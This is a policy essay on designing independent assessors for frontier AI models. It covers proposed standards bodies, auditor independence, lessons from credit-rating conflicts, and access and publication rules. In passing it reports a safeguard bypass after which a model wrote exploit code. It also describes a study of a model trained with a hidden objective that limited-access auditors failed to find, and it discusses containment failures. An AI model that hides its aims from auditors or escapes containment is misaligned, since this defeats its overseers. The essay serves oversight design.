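Independence is weak in all three, since a minister or commissioner appoints the experts, pays them or decides what happens to their warnings. The least expensive protection is to give the experts a legal right to publish. A government could still withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to release the conclusion and the names of those who reached it by a fixed date. This would make it much harder to suppress the work of good experts, though a minister could still appoint compliant ones.

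## Giving the task to an industry-funded body or a hired auditor

The American government's centre for testing AI models has so little money that the companies it tests can outbid it for almost any specialist. One response is to make the companies pay for the assessor, either jointly, through a body that tests all their models, or separately, by each hiring an auditor.

### The Hassabis proposal

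In June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found software flaws and, in one case, written code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that less capable rival models could do the same, but nobody had agreed beforehand whose assessment of the bypass would count, and the company had to switch off both models worldwide. According to TechCentral, a South African news site, Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules, protocol or playbook.

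A month later Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standing assessor. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The United States would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Most of the money would come from the AI industry. The procedure has four stages:

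1. The body chooses benchmarks and minimum scores. Any model that reaches them counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with national security.
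4. Once the tests have proved effective, a pass becomes a condition of release in the American market.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model three days before launch and still comply. Even the full period is slightly longer than the 25 days OpenAI needed to classify its own GPT-6 Astra. A minimum of 30 days, with an extension when the result is unclear, would suit an assessor better.

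The essay promises a board that "includes" independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, but two seats could satisfy that wording. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with Hassabis, reports a stronger commitment, to a majority of independent members. Founders should put that majority in the charter and define "independent" there.

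Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Coordinating a slowdown is risk management, and it would put the assessors under enormous pressure, because one finding could halt work at every company that pays them.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive and Elon Musk as early supporters of the proposal, along with David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulation of technology. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

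### Which parts of FINRA depend on the law

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches trading for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees pay for this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, supervises FINRA.

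Any group of companies could copy FINRA's fees and board, but FINRA's power over its members comes from federal law, which requires brokerages that deal with the public to join.

| Feature of FINRA | What gives it force | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law makes brokers join | A developer can stay out or leave |
| Demands for records | A firm that refuses can lose its membership, and with it its business | Each developer decides what to share, or signs a contract |
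| Fines and expulsion | The SEC and the courts can review and uphold them | An expelled developer can keep selling |
| Common rules for competitors | The SEC approves the rules, which helps to protect them from antitrust claims | Competitors who agree on rules risk being sued |
| Majority of public members on the board | FINRA's own by-laws | Easy to copy |

The antitrust risk is real. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. That authority was written for securities markets, so a similar body with power over AI models would probably need a new law.

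Legal backing hasn't made FINRA strict. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that works for lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG has a commercial reason to find fault with brokers, but even allowing for that, FINRA's decision to label none is hard to justify.

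*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body's test results, by contrast, could show an enemy how to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. It would need security that few new organisations have, and rules agreed in advance on which findings to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify.

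### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and by 4 December no established news outlet had reported its launch.

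李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story, reports that the planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself. They did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be included in its first round of assessments.

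The body's most important power may turn out to be certifying auditors, because this would let the companies decide, through their own organisation, who is qualified to examine them. The organisers' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, though they had not yet approached everyone on it. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Barnes advised the body, she would help set the rules for her own organisation and its competitors. She may well be among the best people for the job, and such conflicts of interest are common in a field with so few specialists.

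A voluntary authority could still usefully set common rules for reporting incidents, which would make the companies' reports comparable without requiring a statute. The authority would be much weaker when a member rejected a finding. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, has noted that comparable international bodies in finance succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, according to TechCentral.

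### A federal agency or each company's own responsibility

Dario Amodei wants the government to make the final decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. An AI agency could block models from its first day, whereas Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary tests.

This solves the problem of a company that refuses to cooperate, but the agency would still need people who can judge a model. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing's staff did much of it for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly forced the nose down. The FAA had the legal power to block the design, but it had relied on Boeing for information about the system, and that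 information was incomplete.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed new federal oversight, and their objections helped to stall the draft order. Zuckerberg welcomed a White House accord in September that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which he said that internal controls and several layers of audits should give people more confidence in the technology.

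A company's own assessment cannot serve as the reference for a government that suspects the company of taking too much risk. The company bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and it gains customers by releasing a model before its rivals do. Self-assessment does have some advantages, because the company can change the model, sees its failures first and cannot blame a regulator for approving it. It also avoids relying on a single official test, which every company might train its models to pass.

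### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei also proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". The results so far differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data or model architecture | Material on chemical and biological weapons for one risk report | Some models, training processes and employees |
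| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | After OpenAI removes confidential information |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed, so readers at least learn of the disagreement. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

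OpenAI announced its assessors, from four organisations, on 16 November. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Staff at Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

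The restriction on conversations matters because an engineer at lunch may mention a failed test that the evaluator would not have known to look for in the documents. If employees know that the company will learn of every such conversation, many will say nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests go wrong. They should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These are good criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. One of its evaluators is owned by Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it would lose business if its clients came to distrust Claude.

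METR said in 2025 that it took no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access to its models, so the company can punish a harsh report by not renewing that access. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want contracts that guarantee both funding and access for several years, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either.

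### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.
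- An internal team checks that these controls work and corrects any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have convened the board committee.

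A company has to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the committee that will receive the auditor's reports, and before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will check. Unless the committee meets early, managers will probably choose the person who examines their work. American law has forbidden this arrangement in listed companies' financial audits since 2002. The audit committee must appoint the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms. To keep managers from having the final say, the AI companies could have the committee confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting, which would cost nothing.

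The accord sets no qualifications for auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm to check its paperwork, and another by hiring METR to examine its models.

An audit of controls also checks whether a company followed its procedures, whereas an authoritative body has to assess how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company promises to run 50 tests for dangerous cyber abilities before each release. An auditor can confirm that the company ran all 50, recorded the results properly and told the board. But if none of the tests could detect the newest kind of attack, the model may still be dangerous even though the controls worked as intended. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless recommend certifying processes and continuous monitoring instead of individual models,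 because models change so quickly and the science of testing them is immature. That is sensible for routine supervision, but a minister who asks whether a particular model can take over a bank's network still needs someone to test the model.

### What California and Illinois add

State laws address two gaps in the accord. According to Crowell & Moring, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in October 2026, create a process to validate AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits.

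The two California bills began in 2025 with different approaches. The original AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. The agency would have published information about them and collected complaints of misconduct. Such registration lets a customer find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it doesn't prove that the auditor can test a frontier model.

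SB 813 originally went further. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, judging applicants partly on their independence from the industry. A certified developer would have had some protection if someone injured by its model sued. That protection would have given developers a good reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. Legislators often change a bill a great deal before they pass it, so the enacted text is the safer guide for anyone who has to comply with either law.

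The Illinois approach creates the steady work that a young auditing profession needs, while the California approach screens auditors. Each is of limited use without the other, because a developer required to commission an audit could choose any firm willing to sign the report, and nobody would have to hire the auditors on a register, however good they were. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would also include independent evaluation and could combine the two approaches.

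### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when the party under assessment pays. These agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 they sold their grades to investors. Then they began to charge the borrowers, or issuers. In the years before the financial crisis, banks used this system to sell securities built from thousands of home loans. It went wrong in three ways:

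- A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, compare their preliminary opinions and pay only for the ratings it liked.
- A few banks supplied most of the business, so an agency that disappointed one of them risked many future fees.
- Banks knew how the agencies' models worked and could adjust a security until it just qualified for the top grade, AAA.

Letting a developer choose which auditor's report to publish does harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous ability, and each of three auditors has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A developer that can consult all three and publish the most favourable report will therefore get a clean one about half the time, compared with 20% of the time if someone else chooses a single auditor.

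The commission that investigated the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. This doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. House prices fell across the country, and agencies with no conflict of interest might also have failed to predict that.

Two other studies are more directly relevant to the fees. The economists John Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that in the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 complex debt securities from the years before the crisis and found that a leading agency had often rated more of the debt AAA than its own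 main model supported. They also found that the securities with the largest adjustments to the model's result later had the worst downgrades.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Investors can eventually compare rating agencies' records because thousands of bonds default or get repaid, but no such comparison is possible for AI catastrophes. This makes the danger greater in AI, because a lenient auditor could keep a good reputation for years. AI auditors also have even fewer customers. An auditor that worked equally for all six signatories of the accord would lose a sixth of its income if one dismissed it. However, evaluators such as METR have a reason not to be lenient, because they care about their standing with other researchers and with donors, who want to hear about dangers.

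### Pooled fees, random assignment and liability

The most promising remedy is to stop companies from choosing the auditors they pay for, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

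The trial changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than a model's ability to deceive. But each part of the scheme has an obvious equivalent in AI. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, a body they do not control would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests.

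Fully random assignment would not work yet, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some of them know only one field, such as biology. The assigning body could instead draw lots among the two or three qualified for a particular task. Rotation also has a drawback, because a team that has spent a year inside a company understands its systems better than a new one does. A reasonable compromise is to keep the embedded team for several years and add a second, assigned auditor for the most important threshold claims.

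In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to new securities. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Anyone who wants AI auditors to be assigned should get this into the first version of the rules, before auditors and their clients have an arrangement they want to keep.

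Liability is harder to get right. The same 2010 law exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted, sales of some new securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended its requirement to include ratings. AI auditors would have even more reason to refuse the work, because a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a catastrophe. Legislators could hold auditors liable for knowingly false or reckless reports, up to a fixed amount, and leave the developer responsible for the damage its model does. This would discourage dishonesty without driving away all the competent auditors.

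Voluntary principles don't do this. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National reports that they are not designed to shape regulation.

### Skills, money and access

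The companies can fairly reply that even a fully independent assessor is useless if it has little expertise and little access to the models. Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funds to attract excellent people and pay for the computing power that large tests require. If the six signatories each paid $50 million a year, they would raise $300 million annually, 20 times the highest estimate of the American centre's budget. The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these models, and they can grant access immediately, without waiting for Congress.

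Most critics accept much of this. Nguyen and colleagues, who have worked for American security and standards agencies and in policy research, think that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing. They would have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and lend engineers to build it. Money for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested" would come only from outside the industry, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. They also warn that a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry as its members acquire new interests.

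This division keeps what the companies do best and removes their influence over the pass mark. Its weakness is that the people who build the shared tools can affect what those tools can measure. An evaluator should therefore be free to use other tools and to say publicly when the shared ones are inadequate.

Foreign governments may still refuse to treat the results as a reference. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body that American companies pay for, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments. China's developers have even less reason to submit their models, and the proposal doesn't explain how anyone would compel them to. An industry-funded body can be a good source of evidence for a government that has none of its own. But before a government designates such a body as the authority, the government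 should be able to name at least one time the body published a finding that a paying member tried to stop.

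## Writing the mandate

A new body has no record of publishing findings that its sponsors tried to stop, so outsiders can judge its independence mainly by its mandate, the document that sets out what it may examine, who its members are and who can overrule them. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that governments should settle the tasks of an international AI body before its staff and money. The same order makes sense for a national body, because founders who appoint the members first will be tempted to pick questions that suit those members.

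### The questions it may answer

Proposals from the autumn of 2026 differ greatly in scope. On 13 October, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about containment, which means keeping AI systems off computers their developers did not intend them to reach. They want an international body to standardise containment methods and to "record and track containment failures", according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" with a much broader mandate to regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models, as Nichols reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

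The narrow scope would suit a new body. Containment failures leave logs, so the body could settle most of its cases and quickly build a record that others can check. But it could not tell a minister whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or whether AI might escape control within a decade. The broad scope covers those questions and adds a decision about release, which gives assessors a reason to bias their findings towards the decision they prefer.

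A mandate can cover all three kinds of claim (rapid, threshold and slow) and still leave the decision to others. It should let the body estimate how far a precaution would lower a risk, since officials need that figure to compare costs and losses. It should not let the body recommend whether to take the precaution. Members should also be able to open a case themselves, because a minister who fears the answer will not ask for an assessment.

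### Members and their interests

Long terms protect members from pressure by whoever might reappoint them. The EU panel's renewable two-year terms give up some of that protection to keep members' knowledge of current models fresh. A single four-year term, with part of the membership replaced each year, is a reasonable compromise. If three of twelve members leave annually, a new government will have chosen at most three members by the end of its first year. National science academies could nominate candidates, and governments could reject a nominee but not substitute their own. Founders who need national quotas, as the EU did, can apply them to a wider roster of specialists.

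Voting members should not work for a developer, have a contract with one or own shares in one, and for two years after leaving a developer they should abstain from votes on claims about it. People with current ties could still give evidence and answer questions. The strictest alternative, excluding anyone who has ever had a tie to a developer, is easy to explain but leaves too few experts. Requiring members only to declare their ties avoids that shortage, but readers would have to guess how much the ties mattered.

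Owning shares in any developer should disqualify a member from voting on all of them, because someone who left OpenAI with shares could gain from a finding that an Anthropic model is dangerous. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly, so a new member might have to spend the first months as an adviser. Members may also hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Barring them from such jobs for a year after they leave would reduce this problem, but the body would have to pay them during that year or it would struggle to recruit.

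These rules can leave too few voters who understand a claim. Suppose five of the twelve members must abstain on a claim about cyberattacks, and only one of the remaining seven has broken into a well-protected system. The vote may be 7 to 0, but six of the seven are relying on one colleague. The mandate should require at least three voters with practical experience in the relevant specialism. If the body can't find them among its members, it should borrow them from its roster or a foreign institute, and if that fails, it should disclose the shortfall in the finding.

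### Access to models and staff

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Under it, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices and arrangements. A company could cite any of these conditions to refuse an evaluation. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

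Drafters should replace such phrases with a list and a deadline. The list should include models that only the company's staff use, versions without the usual safeguards, training records, and logs of what the models did. The deadline could be 24 hours for an urgent claim and 14 days for any other.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests how much the depth of access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Four teams and one model are thin evidence, but an assessor who can only question a model should probably not report that it has no hidden aims.

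The Paris declaration is more definite about access to employees. Its government signatories commit to offering secure and confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. An authoritative body could run such a channel and should be able to interview staff without their managers present.

### Money and publication

If a government sets the assessment body's budget every year, it can cut the budget after an unwelcome report. If developers pay the body directly, it depends on the companies it assesses for income, as credit rating agencies do. A levy on developers reduces both problems if the treasury collects it and passes it on as a fixed five-year grant. The government still has influence when the grant comes up for renewal, but a minister cannot respond to a particular finding by cutting the next year's budget.

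The body also needs a reserve for emergencies. On 3 December, Solomon announced $2 million for cybersecurity research at Canada's AI Safety Institute, days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). Research funding that arrives after an attack may help with the next one, but an assessor needs money to hire specialists and rent computing power on the first day of an emergency.

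The right to publish depends on a few easily overlooked words. Signatories of the Paris declaration agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The scientists' letter recommends that organisations report containment failures to the new body and that these reports "eventually" become public. Neither text specifies who decides what is sensitive or how long publication of the reports can be delayed.

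Some delay in publishing is justified because a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. An AI body could withhold technical details for the same period and still publish its conclusion and probability at once. The developer should have a short time to correct factual errors, but no veto. If the body and the developer disagree about a detail, a judge with security clearance could decide.

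### Recording dissent

The OECD's anti-bribery convention offers one way to stop a single government from blocking a finding. According to IPS Journal, a technical body prepares an assessment of each country and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the assessed country can't block it alone. Under this rule, the United States and China could still block a frontier AI report together. "Consensus minus two" would prevent that, though it might also give both a reason not to join.

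A body of experts can report its views without approving a common text. Each member can write down a probability before and after the discussion, and the body can publish both sets. Anyone who disagrees with the main finding should have a page in the same document to explain why. Publishing names with the estimates makes members accountable for them, but may expose members to pressure from governments or future employers. The mandate could let members keep their estimates anonymous but require them to sign any written dissent.

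### One body or several

Governments could designate several bodies so that one can catch a danger another misses. If three bodies each miss a real danger 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that in one case out of ten, none of the three bodies can detect the danger, perhaps because they all use the same tests. If each body still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 11% of the other cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is 0.2. All three then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ of the dangers, or about 10%. This is about half the rate for a single body, but more than twelve times the rate for three independent ones.

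Adding bodies also adds false alarms if any one of them may raise the alarm. With three bodies, each independently wrong in 5% of harmless cases, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces false alarms but makes missing a real danger more likely.

| Who can raise the alarm | Dangers missed, independent errors | Dangers missed, shared blind spot | False alarms in harmless cases |
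|---|---|---|---|
| A single body | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three together | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that the bodies raise false alarms independently. If they can all mistake the same harmless behaviour for an attack, requiring two to agree will prevent fewer false alarms.

Suppose three bodies with the shared blind spot judge 1,000 claims, of which 10 are real dangers. If any one body can raise the alarm, they catch about 9.0 of the dangers and raise 141 false alarms. If two must agree, they catch 8.7 and raise 7 false alarms. Letting one body act alone therefore catches about 0.3 more dangers but raises 134 more false alarms. By the cost-loss rule, that is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed danger is more than about 450 times the cost of the precaution. An alarm from one body should be enough to start an investigation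 or disconnect a model for a day, but expensive precautions should usually wait until a second body agrees, unless the possible loss is enormous.

Adding a fourth body with the same blind spot would reduce the misses only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while halving the blind spot shared by the original three would reduce them to 5.4%. Founders should therefore spend money on giving the bodies separate tests, members and sources of evidence.

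If several bodies have equal authority, a government can quote whichever one it likes, which is what designation is supposed to prevent. One body should issue the reference assessment, and the others should have a right to see the same evidence and challenge the assessment. The designated body would have to answer each challenge in writing.

### National or international designation

A national body can work within one legal system and, if the law allows, demand a model the same day, but other governments may suspect it of protecting its own country's companies. An international body is easier for many countries to accept, but it can enter a laboratory only if the host government agrees.

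Finland and Norway launched the best-known proposal for an international institution on 21 September 2026. The leaders of 20 countries, including those two, and the president of the European Commission signed it at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the idea by the end of October (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, with sufficient access for qualified evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

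Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The proposal also names nobody to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without a designated assessor, states could spend the first days of a crisis arguing over whether they have grounds to meet.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had already written that the world would probably need something similar for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation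 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Such an agreement would need an assessor to judge which advances are dangerous, but the halt itself is risk management rather than assessment.

The IAEA's habit of setting numbers in advance is worth copying. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and aims to detect within a month if a state diverts that much in a readily usable form. An AI body could likewise set a deadline for detecting each dangerous capability. But AI models are harder to account for than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone who has a copy of a model can make another in minutes. The IAEA's experience also shows the risk of limited access. After the Gulf War of 1991,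 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. An AI inspector who sees only the models a company declares could similarly miss the ones it hides.

Canada wants to model its board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Governments would accept recommendations more readily than inspections. However, a board that can only make recommendations could not regulate the release of models, which Solomon's description implies it would do. On 3 December he called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would go ahead.

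IPS Journal raises a practical problem with all of these designs. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries agree on common rules, works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. The members of an international AI body might therefore have very different jobs, such as regulator, diplomat and industry minister.

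For the next few years, the most workable arrangement seems to be for national institutes to test the models and for an international body to keep the incident registry, define common terms and compare the national findings. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the scientists' letter, compares the registry to the way aviation learns from accidents. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, he said that countries can cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulatory system.

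### Secrecy, rivalry and consent

Companies will not want an international body to see how they train their models, and governments will not want foreigners to see results that would help an attacker. To limit this exposure, assessors could work on the developer's own equipment and take away only their conclusions. They could still see secrets, so they would need security checks. Some governments will also refuse to admit inspectors from a rival state, and the most one can get may be two inspectors from countries that both sides accept.

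Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to work around. Neither country signed the Finnish and Norwegian proposal at launch. President Trump told the UN on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an agency inside the UN but wants to leave the form open so that nobody rejects it only because the UN is involved (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

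Other countries could also proceed without the two powers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarises, suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept independent audits and testing before release. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Macron of France made a similar suggestion to a summit in Barbados on 23 November. A company would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving all these markets at once. But the threat of exclusion would do little to control a model that a company never sells, or one that anybody can download, and Washington might retaliate with tariffs.

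Some people doubt that a new body is necessary. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists who signed the letter partly agree with LeCun, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). If LeCun is right, a registry would still help engineers learn from each other's failures, but an existing cybersecurity agency could run it.

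Getting governments to consent takes time. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and AI researchers called for international "red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but did not specify what the red lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports. In late November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to begin talks on a common framework, which he wanted them to finish within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

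Designating an assessment body requires less consent than a treaty that restricts development, because governments stay free to act against its assessments. Three or four countries can start, and others can join once the body has proved useful.

### Testing the body before anyone needs it

The best exercise resembles the experiment at Anthropic. An outside team hides a dangerous ability or aim in some models, leaves others harmless, and gives the body the usual time to report on each. The team should come from another country's institute or a rival research group. If its members share the body's assumptions, they will hide only dangers that the body already knows how to find.

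A few exercises will not reveal much about a body's accuracy. Suppose a good body misses 20% of hidden dangers and a poor one misses 50%. If the founders tested a body on 20 models with one hidden danger each and failed it for missing eight or more, a good body would fail about 3% of the time and a poor one about 87%. They could also test it on 20 harmless models and fail it for four or more false alarms. A body with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail that test less than 2% of the time. Preparing 40 models is expensive, so the organisers might spread them over two years.

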